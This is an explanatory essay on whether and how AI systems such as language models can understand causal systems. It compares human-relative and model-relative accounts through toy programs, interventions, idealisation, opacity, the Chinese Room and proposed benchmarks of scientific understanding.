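# What it means for an AI system to understand a causal system: human-relative and model-relative accounts

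## What it means to understand a causal system, and relative to whom

A causal system is a set of variables in which changing one from outside changes others in a regular way. Examples include a room with a heater and a thermostat, the tides, a national economy and a running computer program. Philosophers and psychologists have long asked what it takes for a person to understand such a system, and they usually start from the idea that the person sees how its parts depend on one another. Since the arrival of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, researchers have asked the same about machines. They disagree, partly over whether understanding must be defined by human minds or can be defined in a way that also fits systems that process information very differently.

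### Two programs and a falling object

Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding* (2026), imagine two programs that take a number of seconds and return the distance an object falls in that time. LOOK-UP stores a table of observed times and distances. EQUATION has only a formula for the distance, d = 0.5 × g × t², where t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared near the Earth's surface. On the same test, LOOK-UP gives the correct distance for 83% of the inputs and EQUATION for 76%. EQUATION does worse because its formula leaves out air friction, which affected every fall in LOOK-UP's table.

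LOOK-UP scores higher, but most people will hesitate to say that it understands falling objects better. Chen and colleagues point to one reason, which is that EQUATION succeeds and LOOK-UP fails for a time that is missing from the table. (The figures below, and the case of the Moon, are additions to their example.) For 2.5 seconds, EQUATION returns 0.5 × 9.8 × 6.25, or 30.6 metres, while a table of whole seconds has no row to return. An unlisted time is still a fairly easy test, because a programmer could change LOOK-UP to average the rows on either side, which without friction would give about 31.9 metres.

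The Moon is a harder case. There g is about 1.62, so an object falls 0.5 × 1.62 × 4 = 3.24 metres in 2 seconds, against 19.6 on Earth. Averaging rows doesn't help, because every row comes from Earth. But EQUATION gets this right only if g is a variable that it can set. If the programmer typed 9.8 into the formula as a fixed number, the program also returns 19.6 metres for the Moon, about six times the correct distance.

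### Interventions and counterfactuals

Setting g to 1.62 is an intervention, written do(g = 1.62). Intervening on a variable means fixing its value from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it, while leaving the other mechanisms unchanged. In a model made of equations, we replace that variable's equation with a constant and keep the rest. Interventions give a definite meaning to counterfactuals, which are claims about what would happen if things were different. For example, if g were set to 1.62, an object falling for 2 seconds would cover 3.24 metres.

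Setting a value is different from observing it. The standard illustration, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, is a barometer. Low atmospheric pressure moves the needle and also brings a storm, so the reading is good evidence about the weather. Pushing the needle down by hand doesn't cause a storm. In symbols, P(storm | needle = low) differs from P(storm), but P(storm | do(needle = low)) equals P(storm). Similarly, an onlooker can use a stopwatch next to the falling object to work out how far it has fallen, but winding the hand forward doesn't affect the object.

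Two models can therefore agree about everything observed and still disagree about causes. Suppose that some data fit these equations, where U and V stand for all the influences left out:

Y = 2X + U
Z = X + 3Y + V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives Z = 7X + W, where W = 3U + V. Replacing the second equation with this one leaves the solutions unchanged, but the two pairs conflict as causal claims. Raising Y by one unit from outside raises Z by three under the original pair but does not change Z under the rewritten one. Without further assumptions about the omitted influences, more measurements of X, Y and Z will not settle which pair is correct, but an experiment on Y will.

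The philosopher James Woodward lists four conditions that an intervention on X must meet in such an experiment to show X's effect on Y. The intervention must be the only thing that determines X. It must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X, as happens when patients recover because they were given a pill and not because of what was in it. It must not result from something that affects Y by another route, and it must leave Y's other causes as they were. Carrying a real ball to the Moon fails these conditions, because the trip changes gravity and removes the air at the same time. Setting g in EQUATION meets them, because EQUATION has no term for air.

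### Prediction, explanation and understanding

A prediction is only an output, such as "19.6 metres", and both programs make predictions. An explanation answers the question why. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation*, explaining an event historically meant identifying its cause. An explanation in that sense can exist in a book that nobody reads, whereas understanding is a state of whoever or whatever has it.

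Having an explanation of something can differ from understanding it, though philosophers disagree about how much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives an example from Bradford Skow in which someone who knows that litmus paper turned red because it was dipped in acid may still not understand why it turned red, having no idea how acid does that. Stephen Grimm objects that this demands too much, since people seem to understand why their eyes water when they chop onions, though few could describe the mechanism. Others reply that people do understand in such cases, but only a little. On this view, understanding comes in degrees, which also suits the two programs better than a yes-or-no judgment.

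The feeling of understanding is a separate matter. The philosopher of science Carl Hempel distrusted talk of understanding because bad explanations can satisfy people too. Research by the psychologist Frank Keil supports his concern. Keil found that people often believe they understand how a helicopter gets its lift, or how pedals drive a bicycle, when they are badly mistaken. Henk de Regt later argued that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, so a program's lack of it does not by itself settle whether the program understands.

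### Who understands what, and what would show it

Chen and colleagues treat understanding as a relation between a system, S, and a target, T. The question "Does S understand T?" has no definite answer until someone has specified both. LOOK-UP's target might be only how certain objects fell in the Earth's air. If its rows are real measurements, Chen and colleagues allow that one might credit it with some understanding of that target, but they find it too generous to say that it understands gravity.

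A claim about understanding must also specify which system is supposed to understand. "Do language models understand English?" may be about a whole class of programs, one trained model, that model with internet access, or the model and a person working as a unit. In the Moon case, a copy of EQUATION with 9.8 typed into it can answer correctly about the Moon only if a programmer changes the number, so the credit belongs to the program and the programmer together.

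Chen and colleagues imagine two scientists who agree on all the facts about the two programs but disagree about what a test score means. Dr Benchmark thinks the score at least partly constitutes understanding, so LOOK-UP understands more. Dr Decode thinks the score is only indirect evidence of understanding, and that EQUATION understands more because its internal structure captures something about how the data came about. Running the test again would not settle the disagreement, since they already agree on the scores.

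On ability accounts, understanding consists in what a system can do, while on internal-model accounts it consists in having the right internal representation of the target. Dr Benchmark's verdict does not follow from ability accounts in general. If the relevant abilities include giving answers for times that aren't listed, EQUATION ranks higher on both kinds of account, though for different reasons.

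The same gap between evidence of understanding and understanding itself appears in real exams. GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, scored within the top 10% on the American bar exam. Examiners take a law student's high score as evidence of legal understanding, and the score plausibly reflects relevant knowledge, experience and an ability to handle new cases. GPT-4 had no legal experience, and its score may not have reflected the ability to generalise that the exam measures in people. Inferring legal understanding from GPT-4's score therefore needs a separate justification.

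### Language models, and a second question in the same words

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) describe how it works in *Understanding Large Language Models*. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words ("unhappiness" may become "un", "h" and "appiness"), and turns each token into a list of numbers. A series of layers then adjusts these lists based on the earlier text, so the numbers for "bat" may lose their animal features if "baseball" came before. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts the parameters over enormous amounts of text so that the model predicts the next token better. Developers then train the model further on examples of instructions and on human ratings of its answers, and often on working through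 problems in writing before it answers. The parameters stay fixed after training, but the model's internal activations, which are the values its artificial neurons take on while it processes a text, change with every input. Researchers can record all the activations and train a probe, a small program that reads a particular piece of information from them. Using activations from the twelfth layer of a small model called Llama-3-8B, Bürger and colleagues built a probe that distinguished true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy.

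People now ask both whether a language model understands some part of the world, such as falling objects or contract law, and whether anyone understands the language model. The model is itself a causal system, since changing a token or an activation can change its output. Chen and colleagues apply the same framework to both questions, with the model as S in the first and T in the second.

Whether people understand a system and whether the system understands its subject are independent questions. Anyone can understand LOOK-UP completely by reading its table from top to bottom, but this doesn't improve LOOK-UP's own grasp of gravity. Language models may be the reverse case, in which the system understands its subject but people don't understand the system. As Keller and Eisenmann point out, engineers know the hardware, the sequence of matrix multiplications and the training objective, but still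 cannot predict many of the resulting abilities or say what procedure produces them. Calling a model a "black box" therefore describes people's understanding of it and is no evidence that the model fails to understand its subject.

### What "human" could mean in the standard

*The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2023) describes a field split almost evenly. In a 2022 survey of 480 natural-language-processing researchers, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some nontrivial sense. Mitchell and Krakauer framed the dispute around "humanlike" understanding, which they took to rest on concepts and causal mental models. They also asked whether the systems might show a new, nonhuman form of understanding. "Humanlike" covers several requirements, and a system could meet some without meeting others.

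Some accounts are human-relative in the capacities they require. For example, some philosophers hold that a deeper kind of understanding requires conscious imagination. Someone who has been told that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth may grasp this in a new way on seeing a bowling ball beside a peppercorn. If that experience is part of understanding, and if programs have no experiences, then EQUATION does not fully understand falling, however well it computes. But consciousness is not unique to humans, so such an account is human-relative only to the extent that human experience sets the standard for what counts.

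An account of understanding may separately require that a system use human concepts. Imagine a third program that multiplies t by the square root of g, keeps only the result, q, and returns half of q squared. For the Moon and 2 seconds, q is about 2.55 and the output is 3.24 metres. The output always matches EQUATION's, but textbooks have no everyday name for q. After the first step, a researcher will not find gravity and time as separate quantities inside the program. On an account that requires those concepts, the program does not understand falling objects, even though it can answer every question about them that EQUATION can. Real networks raise the same difficulty. Keller and Eisenmann report that when researchers had GPT-4 describe what the neurons in the older model GPT-2 respond to, the descriptions fitted more than 1,000 neurons well but failed for the vast majority. One reason is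 that many neurons match no concept that people have.

An account can also be relative to an audience. The formula for falling objects explains a great deal to someone who can square a number and nothing to a small child. But the thesis that an explanation is only ever good *for* somebody can be weaker than it looks. Woodward and Ross (2021), in *Notes to Scientific Explanation*, suggest that a theory depends on context in a thoroughgoing way only if the dependence remains after the context is stated. "This explains the fall to readers who know algebra" states its audience, so it is true or false no matter who is asking.

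In practice, someone can make one of these demands without the other. A hospital could reasonably require an explanation of a diagnostic program that the hospital's doctors can follow, while accepting that the program understands the disease in terms they cannot follow.

### The alternatives

A model-relative account defines understanding by the representations, abilities and limits of the system in question, human or not. Angela Potochnik argues that scientists' interests and cognitive limits lead them to concentrate on some causal patterns in a complicated world and neglect others. A model-relative account extends this idea to programs, which have different limits and might pick out different patterns. The program that works with q can therefore count as understanding through its own variable. The risk is that the standard becomes too easy to meet. If it depended only on each system's own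 abilities and limits, LOOK-UP would count as understanding falling objects perfectly, judged by what a table can hold. The account therefore needs some requirement that is independent of the system, and an obvious candidate is giving correct answers about interventions on the target.

On an observer-independent account, what counts as understanding or explanation does not vary with who holds it. The theory of causation gives this some support. Peter Menzies and Huw Price once proposed that A causes B if and only if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. That ties causation to the experience of acting, and it has difficulty with causes that no agent could manipulate, such as the friction between continental plates or events in the very early universe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causation favours interventions instead, because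 the conditions for a clean intervention mention only causes and effects, so a natural process can meet them with nobody present. On this view, it would be true that an object falls 3.24 metres in 2 seconds when g is 1.62 m/s² even if people had never existed.

So the causal facts may well be independent of any observer, but understanding them may not be. John Greco separates the object of understanding from its vehicle. A map of Midtown Manhattan is a vehicle, and the layout of the streets is the object one understands by using it. EQUATION and the program that works with q have the same object but different vehicles. One can hold that the object is the same for everybody and still think that a good vehicle for one kind of mind is useless to another. Most of the disagreement between human-relative and model-relative accounts is about which vehicles should count.

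## Accounts that tie understanding to human minds

Philosophers have given at least four reasons for tying understanding to human minds: understanding takes skills that human scientists have, limited minds need simplified theories, grasping something involves conscious experience, and the word "understanding" gets its meaning from human cases. Someone can accept any one of these reasons and reject the rest.

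### The argument from skill

Henk de Regt's account grew out of a dispute between physicists. In the 1920s, Werner Heisenberg and others produced a version of quantum theory based on abstract calculations with matrices (tables of numbers). Erwin Schrödinger complained in a footnote that the theory was unintelligible, because he thought nobody could understand an atom without picturing it in space and time. De Regt recounts this in an interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 225 Henk De Regt* (2025). He agrees with Schrödinger that scientists need intelligible theories, but denies that a theory must always be pictured to be intelligible, because pictures are a tool that many people find helpful for using a theory and others can do without.

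De Regt's criterion, which he developed from a remark of Heisenberg's, is that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can see its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. For example, one theory holds that a gas consists of tiny moving molecules. Someone who is good at using it can see, without calculating the amount, that heating a sealed container of gas will raise the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often.

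The argument from this criterion to a human-relative account has four premises:

1. Scientists understand a phenomenon by building a model that explains it with the help of a theory.
2. They can build such a model only if the theory is intelligible to them.
3. Whether a theory is intelligible to someone depends on that person's skills and background knowledge.
4. The skills in question are human skills.

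If understanding depends on a person's skills and background, it is relative to context. De Regt and Dieks (2003) argue in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* that the theories that count as intelligible can change over time. Intelligibility is still not a matter of taste, because a teacher can check whether a particular student sees how heating a gas affects its pressure.

In Newton's day, people found it incomprehensible that gravity should act across empty space, but later they got used to it. The physicist and philosopher Ernst Mach concluded from this that intelligibility is only familiarity and should play no part in judging theories. De Regt accepts that standards change, but he replies that being familiar with an idea differs from being able to use it. A reader who has seen the word "manifold" a hundred times may find it familiar and still be unable to do anything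 with it. Conversely, Christiaan Huygens could follow Newton's mathematics but rejected the theory because it did not fit his picture of nature as a machine.

The weak point is the claim that the skills must be human, since the other premises don't mention human beings. De Regt says he was thinking only of human scientists when he wrote his book. He adds that if science is an essentially human activity, this excludes artificial understanding "almost by definition", but such a definition would not show that machines lack the skills.

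EQUATION, the program with the formula for falling objects, does not meet the criterion because it only does exact calculations. But a programmer could easily write a program that stores only directions of change, such as "stronger gravity, greater distance". This program would produce some consequences of the theory without exact calculation, but hardly anyone would say that it understands gravity. It couldn't use the theory to model something new, such as a ball thrown sideways. That limitation has nothing to do with not being human, and a program that could also build such models would seem to have the skills that de Regt describes.

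De Regt himself is hesitant. He and his colleagues have proposed testing machines by the questions they can answer, but he points out that this test drops the requirement of an intelligible theory, which is crucial to his own account. It is unclear whether a neural network has theories. The philosopher Florian Boge suggests that networks may lack concepts but have "functional concept proxies", internal states that play the role of concepts. De Regt thinks that further research might find something similar for theories. The argument from skill therefore gives a reason to examine a machine's internal workings before crediting it with understanding, but it does not rule out machine understanding.

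### The argument from cognitive limits

According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Angela Potochnik's 2017 book, *Idealization and the Aims of Science*, is based on the assumptions that science is the project of human beings with limited minds and that the world they study is extremely complex. Potochnik explains in *Idealization and Many Aims* that many causes influence any event, that they often influence each other, and that they can be traced back indefinitely. People cannot take all this in, so simple patterns are valuable to them. To bring out a simple pattern, scientists idealise, which means that they make assumptions without regard to their truth, often knowing that they are false.

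Her main example is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure P, volume V, amount n and temperature T of a gas through a constant R. The law assumes that molecules are points that do not affect each other, which is false of every real gas. The van der Waals equation corrects for the size of the molecules and the attraction between them. For 44 grams of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin in a 25-litre container, the ideal gas law gives a pressure of 0.985 atmospheres and the van der Waals equation gives 0.981. In a one-litre container the figures are 24.6 and 22.1, so the ideal gas law's figure is about 11% too high. But the ideal gas law applies unchanged to many gases, while the van der Waals equation needs two constants that differ from gas to gas.

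On Potochnik's account, someone understands a phenomenon by grasping a causal pattern that the phenomenon fits and that bears on what they want to know. Her example is a can of hairspray in a car on a hot day. The pressure in the can rises with the temperature, roughly as the ideal gas law predicts. The car also traps heat, because sunlight gets in through the windows more easily than infrared radiation gets out. Both patterns are real, but someone worried about the can bursting and someone studying the greenhouse effect need different ones. If understanding depends on the needs and limits of those who seek it, and they are human, then understanding seems to be human-relative.

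Laplace's demon is a good test of this argument. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knows every force in nature and the position of everything at one instant, and can analyse all of it. In the translation that Science ABC prints, "nothing would be uncertain" for such a being, and it would see the future as clearly as the past. The demon could predict the pressure in the hairspray can by following every molecule, so it would not need the ideal gas law.

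People disagree about whether the demon would understand the gas. It could predict the result of any intervention, which is a strong reason to think it would. But *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008) quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who doubts that following molecules is enough. A computer that tracked every molecule in a glass of water would produce only "a mountain of computer tape", and Weinberg asks how anyone would recognise temperature or turbulence in it. The demon could compute those quantities too, since it can compute anything, but it doesn't need them to predict what the gas will do.

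Either way, the demon shows that Potochnik's argument applies only to minds with limits, because a mind without them would not have this reason to idealise. But a limited mind need not be human. A 250-millilitre glass of water contains about 8.4 × 10²⁴ molecules. Recording the position and velocity of every molecule at a single instant would take six numbers per molecule and fill about 400 trillion one-terabyte drives. No computer that anyone could build comes close to being the demon, so computers also have to ignore most of the detail. The argument therefore supports tying understanding to some limited mind, human or not. Researchers have since tried to state such limits formally, in terms of computation.

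Machine learning may still be closer to Laplace's demon than people are. Srećković, Berber and Filipović (2021), in *The Automated Laplacean Demon*, argue that the characteristics that make it powerful with large datasets also make it particularly unsuitable for explaining. If so, a program might have less use for simple patterns than a scientist has. This difference of degree would change which patterns suit the program, but it wouldn't show that none do.

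A defender of the human-relative account can appeal to human interests instead of human limits. In *Abandoning Veritism*, Potochnik describes science as "an exercise in connecting human agents to the world". After wildfires in North America, mountain bluebirds settle in the burnt areas, and the more aggressive western bluebirds eventually displace them. One biologist may want to know why western bluebirds are aggressive and another why some of them stay where they are, and each will simplify what the other studies. The defender could say that a program has no curiosity of its own, and that its developers or users decide what is relevant. This is a fair point about where the purpose comes from. But junior researchers often work on questions that other people chose, and we don't conclude that they can't understand the answers.

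### Opacity, and to whom

Because humans and machines have different limits, computers now do parts of science that people cannot follow, yet people still have to understand and evaluate the methods. Humphreys calls this practical problem the anthropocentric predicament. Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque relative to an agent X at a time t if X does not know, at t, all the elements of the process that matter for knowledge. The process is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

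An equation may be opaque to a student until the student reads the code. A simulation that performs 10¹⁵ calculations is essentially opaque to a person, who would need about 32 million years to check it at one calculation per second. It may not be essentially opaque to another computer. Neither kind of opacity bears on whether the simulation understands the climate, or whatever else it represents.

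Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, adds the practical condition that the person responsible for a decision must be able to follow the steps in time. Under this condition, a process might be opaque to a doctor who has ten minutes but transparent to an auditor who has a year.

Others object to Humphreys's definition itself. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, accepts that simulations include too many computations but finds the definition too narrow. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity, including some in machine learning, does not arise from the limits of agents. If he is right, that opacity belongs to the process itself, and an observer-independent account would fit it better. Humphreys's own definition is not human-relative either, because X can be any cognitive agent.

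### Whether understanding must be true

Because idealisations are false, philosophers dispute whether understanding must be true. Those who think it must are called factivists. EQUATION shows why the question is difficult. It ignores air friction, while LOOK-UP's measurements are all accurate. If understanding only required accurate information, LOOK-UP would understand falling objects better.

Factivists usually answer that the false assumption is not part of the explanation. As Potochnik reports, Christopher Pincock holds that a genuine explanation consists of true propositions and that idealisations contribute in some other way. Kareem Khalifa requires only an approximately true explanation and treats idealisations as aids to human thought. Michael Strevens reads an idealisation as a statement about what makes no difference to the thing being explained, so "assume there is no air" means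 that air doesn't matter to it.

Potochnik thinks that idealisations help *because* they are false. Biologists explain cooperation with game theory, the mathematics of strategic choices, and assume that a strategy spreads in proportion to its success. Adding the genetics of real inheritance would make the account more accurate, but it would also hide a pattern found in both bacteria and governments. She also points out that scientists keep using the ideal gas law when they have more accurate equations, which is odd if they want as much truth as possible.

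The two sides differ most clearly over causes that do make a difference. Strevens's reading works well for a hammer that falls off a table, where air hardly matters. It works less well for EQUATION's test, in which friction caused wrong answers. Potochnik allows idealisations even in such cases. Biologists who study natural selection often assume an infinitely large population, because this removes genetic drift, the effect of chance on which traits spread. She thinks the assumption is acceptable even if drift influenced the outcome, as long as drift did not overwhelm selection. The same assumption is useless to a biologist who wants to understand drift.

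Potochnik denies that factivism, the truth requirement, can be saved by asking explanations to be true of patterns instead of particular phenomena. She agrees with Currie, who points out in *Big Dragons on Small Islands* that scientists say a great deal that is true about patterns, even if they say little that is strictly true of particular phenomena. In her view, people can know that a gas fits the pattern of the ideal gas law, but cannot know that PV = nRT holds in it, because it doesn't hold exactly. She still rejects this defense of factivism because the scientist set out to explain the gas.

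De Regt goes further than most in saying that the phlogiston theory gave eighteenth-century chemists understanding, though the oxygen theory gives more. The phlogiston theory explained burning by the release of a substance that does not exist. Hubert and Malfatti, in *Towards Ideal Understanding*, include sufficient truth among five necessary conditions for understanding something as fully as conceivable. Both views could be right if truth is necessary only for perfect understanding.

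Neither side defends falsehood in general, and Potochnik still requires accuracy. If EQUATION made mistakes in multiplication, its errors would not reveal any pattern. De Regt makes a similar distinction for language models. Their odd mistakes, such as miscounting the letters in a word, are errors in the output and may not come from a simplified representation of anything.

If idealisations are only aids to understanding, people and machines could use different aids and still understand exactly the same thing. But if Potochnik is right, the content of an explanation can vary with the limits and interests of whoever is using it.

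### The argument from experience

People can believe something without grasping it. Bourget (2015), in *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding*, gives the example of someone who sees no colours at all and who believes, correctly, that ripe tomatoes are red. An argument against machine understanding can start from there:

1. Understanding something requires grasping it, and not only believing it.
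2. What grasping adds to belief is conscious experience.
3. Computer programs have no conscious experience.

If all three are true, programs don't understand anything. The main objection is to the second premise. On the inferential theory of grasping, the colour-blind person lacks the ability to draw certain conclusions. Bourget finds the theory based on consciousness more plausible. *Why Mary left her room* (2023) endorses his arguments and describes grasping as matching what one experiences to what one thinks.

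The tomato example favours Bourget's side because redness is at least partly a matter of how things look, whereas how pressure depends on temperature is not. Suppose a colour-blind botanist can say how every change in temperature, water or hormones would affect a tomato's ripening. She may be missing something about red, but it is hard to say what she is missing about the causes of ripening. Bourget's side could reply that the relevant experience is in thinking, such as a conscious sense of how the causes fit together. They would then need to explain what this experience adds to her ability to answer questions about ripening, especially since people can have the same sense when they are badly wrong.

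In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) uses a different argument, the Chinese Room, to argue that running a program can't be enough for understanding, whatever the program. He imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he sees only as squiggles. He has rules in English for matching the squiggles by shape and handing others back. To people outside, the results read like a Chinese speaker's answers to their questions. Searle is doing everything a computer with the same program would do, and he still doesn't understand any Chinese.

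We can imagine the same room for a causal system. The rules tell the man to square the number on a slip of paper, multiply by 9.8, halve the result and pass it out. He can run EQUATION this way without knowing that the numbers stand for seconds and metres.

The best-known objection is the systems reply, which *The Systems Reply* (Lee, 2002) quotes from Searle's own paper. It holds that the man is "merely part of the whole system" and that the understanding belongs to the whole system. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and the data and do all the calculations in his head. Nothing in the system would then be outside the man, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

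Defenders of the systems reply can say that memorising the rules doesn't make the man and the system the same. The man has no idea what the Chinese story was about when someone asks him in English, but the right answer comes out when someone asks in Chinese. His sincere report that he understands nothing is evidence about the English speaker, but may not be evidence about the system he is running. In an exchange in The New York Review of Books, Searle insisted that "bits of paper" add nothing to the powers of the man's brain. His critic replied that nobody had claimed they added anything to the man by himself.

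The Chinese Room shows that part of a system can fail to understand what it is processing. Searle and his critics both need a further premise about what understanding requires to settle whether the whole system understands. The contents of the rule book may also matter. Chen and colleagues mention a related case from the philosopher Ned Block, in which a system mimics intelligence with look-up tables. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a table with a row for every possible 20-word message would need 10⁸⁰ rows, about the number of atoms in the observable universe. A rule book that anyone could use must therefore contain general rules, and our reaction to a look-up table may not apply to them.

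Even if Searle is right, his conclusion allows for understanding in nonhumans. He says that anything capable of understanding must have causal powers equal to those of the brain. Another animal might have those powers, and so might a machine that duplicated them rather than merely running a program.

### The argument from the concept

We learn the word "understand" from human cases. A teacher explains fractions, the pupil solves a problem that wasn't in the lesson, and someone says that the pupil has understood. According to this argument, such cases give the word its meaning, and human beings are the only clear examples of understanding something and explaining it in language. The claim that a very different kind of system understands is therefore either a metaphor, as when people say that a thermostat "knows" the room is cold, or has no clear meaning.

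But a word can apply to more than the cases from which people learn it. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, consider a similar argument, that human cognition is the only appropriate yardstick for language models because it is the only undisputed example of cognition and because the models learn from human text. They agree that research has to start from the human case. But they use the philosopher Ali Boyle's idea of an "investigative kind" to treat human abilities as a template for the search rather than as conditions that every system must meet.

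In their example, a model that has learned a general method for adding numbers is competent at addition even if people use another method. A model that relies on a giant table of memorised sums is not competent, because it can't do new ones. We use human addition to decide what counts as success, which is getting new sums right, but the system doesn't have to follow human steps such as carrying the one.

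The philosopher Freeborn proposes to regiment the term "understanding", replacing its loose everyday meaning with an exact definition in terms of an accurate internal model. Other everyday words have been given exact definitions too. For example, people first judged how hot things were by touch, and physicists now have a definition of temperature that applies to the inside of a star.

A defender can object that this changes the subject. A patient who asks whether her doctor understands her illness may want to know whether he has any idea what the pain is like, and he could have an accurate internal model of the illness without knowing that. The host of Brain Inspired has a related worry. He is willing to say that machines understand in de Regt's sense, but thinks the word then means something less special than when he applies it to people.

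This objection is strong for some uses of the word "understanding" and weak for others. People ordinarily take understanding a machine or a disease to include being able to say what would happen if things were different. A definition that keeps this part hasn't completely changed the subject, though it should state what it leaves out. A definition that requires the human way of doing things also has a problem, because it settles in advance a question that Millière and Rathkopf think evidence should decide.

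### What a defender can still hold

Someone who gives up the claim that only humans can understand can still hold that conscious grasping is a kind of understanding in its own right, and that people value it for more than the predictions it allows. Both claims are consistent with a machine having another kind of understanding.

They can also say that human understanding is one of the aims of science. Humphreys distinguishes completely automated science from a hybrid situation, in which people work with machines and must use the results. He expects the hybrid situation in the near term, and says that theories and simulations must then suit people as well as computers. De Regt has come to think that whether machines understand may be less interesting than how scientists can work with them and whether their output is intelligible to us.

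Some computer-generated proofs, for example, are so long and complicated that no mathematician can survey the whole. Such a proof may establish that a conjecture is true but leave mathematicians with little idea why. Even if the program understood why, mathematicians would still have to find an explanation they could follow.

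## Understanding as the ability to answer causal questions

A physics teacher tests whether a student understands springs by asking questions, including some about things that never happened, not by examining the student's brain. Ability accounts define understanding as the ability to answer such questions. This definition doesn't mention human beings, so it is an obvious candidate for a standard that people and machines could share.

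### What would have happened otherwise

Chen and colleagues report that James Woodward explains the metaphor of "seeing" how things are connected as the ability to answer the question "What if things had been different?" Someone who understands a system can say how a change in one part would affect the others, and which changes would make no difference.

For example, a weight on a spring bounces with a period of T = 2π√(m/k), where m is the weight's mass and k is the spring's stiffness. With a mass of 1 kilogram and a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, T is 0.63 seconds. If the stiffness had been 400, T would have been 0.31 seconds. If someone had pulled the weight down a little further before letting go, T would have been the same. A student who has only memorised "0.63 seconds" can't work out T in either of these other cases.

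*Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (Barman, Caron and colleagues, 2024) uses springs to distinguish two kinds of counterfactual question. One kind is about changing a variable already in the model, such as the spring's stiffness. The other is about an outside influence that the formula has no term for, such as the spring breaking. Someone who calculates a period of oscillation for the broken spring has a good formula but doesn't know when it applies.

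Woodward's test requires correct answers, but some of the assumptions used to reach them can be false. A supporter of the test can therefore accept idealisations, such as the formula's assumption that the spring is weightless, without settling the dispute over factivism.

### Manipulating a representation

The test doesn't specify what someone uses to find the answers. Daniel Wilkenfeld (2013), in *Understanding as representation manipulability*, adds that they must use a representation. He observes that understanding a thing is related to being able to manipulate it. Since understanding is mental, he requires only mental manipulation. An astronomer can't move a star, but she can think through what its planets would do if it lost half its mass.

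According to Wilkenfeld, understanding something means being able to manipulate a representation of it, and practical effects determine which representations count. Suppose a tenant has memorised the plan of a building's heating pipes but doesn't know how to use it. A plumber who has memorised the same plan can imagine closing a valve and trace the pipes to find which radiators would go cold. Wilkenfeld means the account to cover understanding of people and works of art as well as causal systems.

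A representation can be useful without being very accurate. Wilkenfeld (2017), in *Muddy understanding*, treats accuracy and ability as separate scales for assessing understanding. A later account, *Understanding as Usability and Context-Sensitivity to Interests* (2023), drops accuracy and requires only that someone can manipulate a representation to satisfy the interests that matter in the context. This may be too permissive for causal systems. A navigator can find a ship's position by imagining the stars on a sphere that turns around the Earth. But if the Earth stopped rotating, the stars would stop crossing the sky at night, whereas the imagined sphere would keep turning. Because a useful representation can give the wrong answer to a causal question in this way, there is a reason to keep Woodward's questions in a test of causal understanding.

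### A benchmark for people and machines

Barman and colleagues want to measure scientific understanding in people, programs, and people working with programs. They point out that examiners rarely inspect the mechanisms behind a person's answers, and see no reason why understanding couldn't arise from different mechanisms. In their view, critics who say language models don't understand because they don't work like brains are applying a condition that nobody applies to students.

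Their benchmark has three kinds of question. What-questions test whether the agent has the relevant information, such as the charge of the electron. Why-questions, such as why both hedgehogs and bears hibernate, test whether it can arrange information into an explanation. The hardest are counterfactual questions like the ones about the spring, which they call "w-questions". They include the easier kinds because understanding comes in degrees, and a test with only w-questions would give zero to both a student who can explain a good deal and one who knows nothing.

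Experts in each field would write the questions, keep the answers off the internet and run the test several times. The score depends on the number of correct answers, with different weights for different questions, and the pass mark depends on the context. Barman and colleagues do not fix the weights, although changing them can change who scores higher. Suppose there are ten questions of each kind. A well-read student answers ten what-questions, five why-questions and no w-questions, while a simulation answers all ten w-questions and nothing else. If every question is worth one point, the student wins 15 to 10. If the three kinds are worth one, two and three points respectively, the simulation wins 30 to 20.

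Barman and colleagues might doubt that the simulation is possible, because they think anyone who can answer w-questions should also be able to answer why-questions. But EQUATION can calculate how far something would fall on the Moon and can't explain why it would fall that far. Stuart's *Pragmatic Understanding and AI* separates explanatory understanding from pragmatic understanding, which is roughly being able to do something. EQUATION seems to have some pragmatic understanding but no explanatory understanding. A programmer could add an interface that compares two of its outputs and prints "because gravity is weaker there". EQUATION would then get credit for answering a why-question, although its knowledge of gravity hadn't changed.

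Mario Krenn and colleagues had earlier suggested a standard that involves a human audience, under which an AI has gained scientific understanding if it can transfer that understanding to a human expert. In their test, a referee questions the AI and its human student separately, and the AI passes if the referee can't distinguish their explanations by quality. Barman and colleagues object that a good teacher may have a bad student, and that two equally wrong explanations would also be hard to tell apart. They would test the student before and after the lessons, and test the teacher separately. A program could then get full marks for its own understanding even if it got very low marks for teaching.

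### The machine that looks everything up

De Regt helped design the benchmark but still hesitates to call success on it real understanding. A machine that Block describes in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* is a good reason to share De Regt's hesitation. Block argues against the idea that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to anything anyone might say, and his argument applies equally well to understanding.

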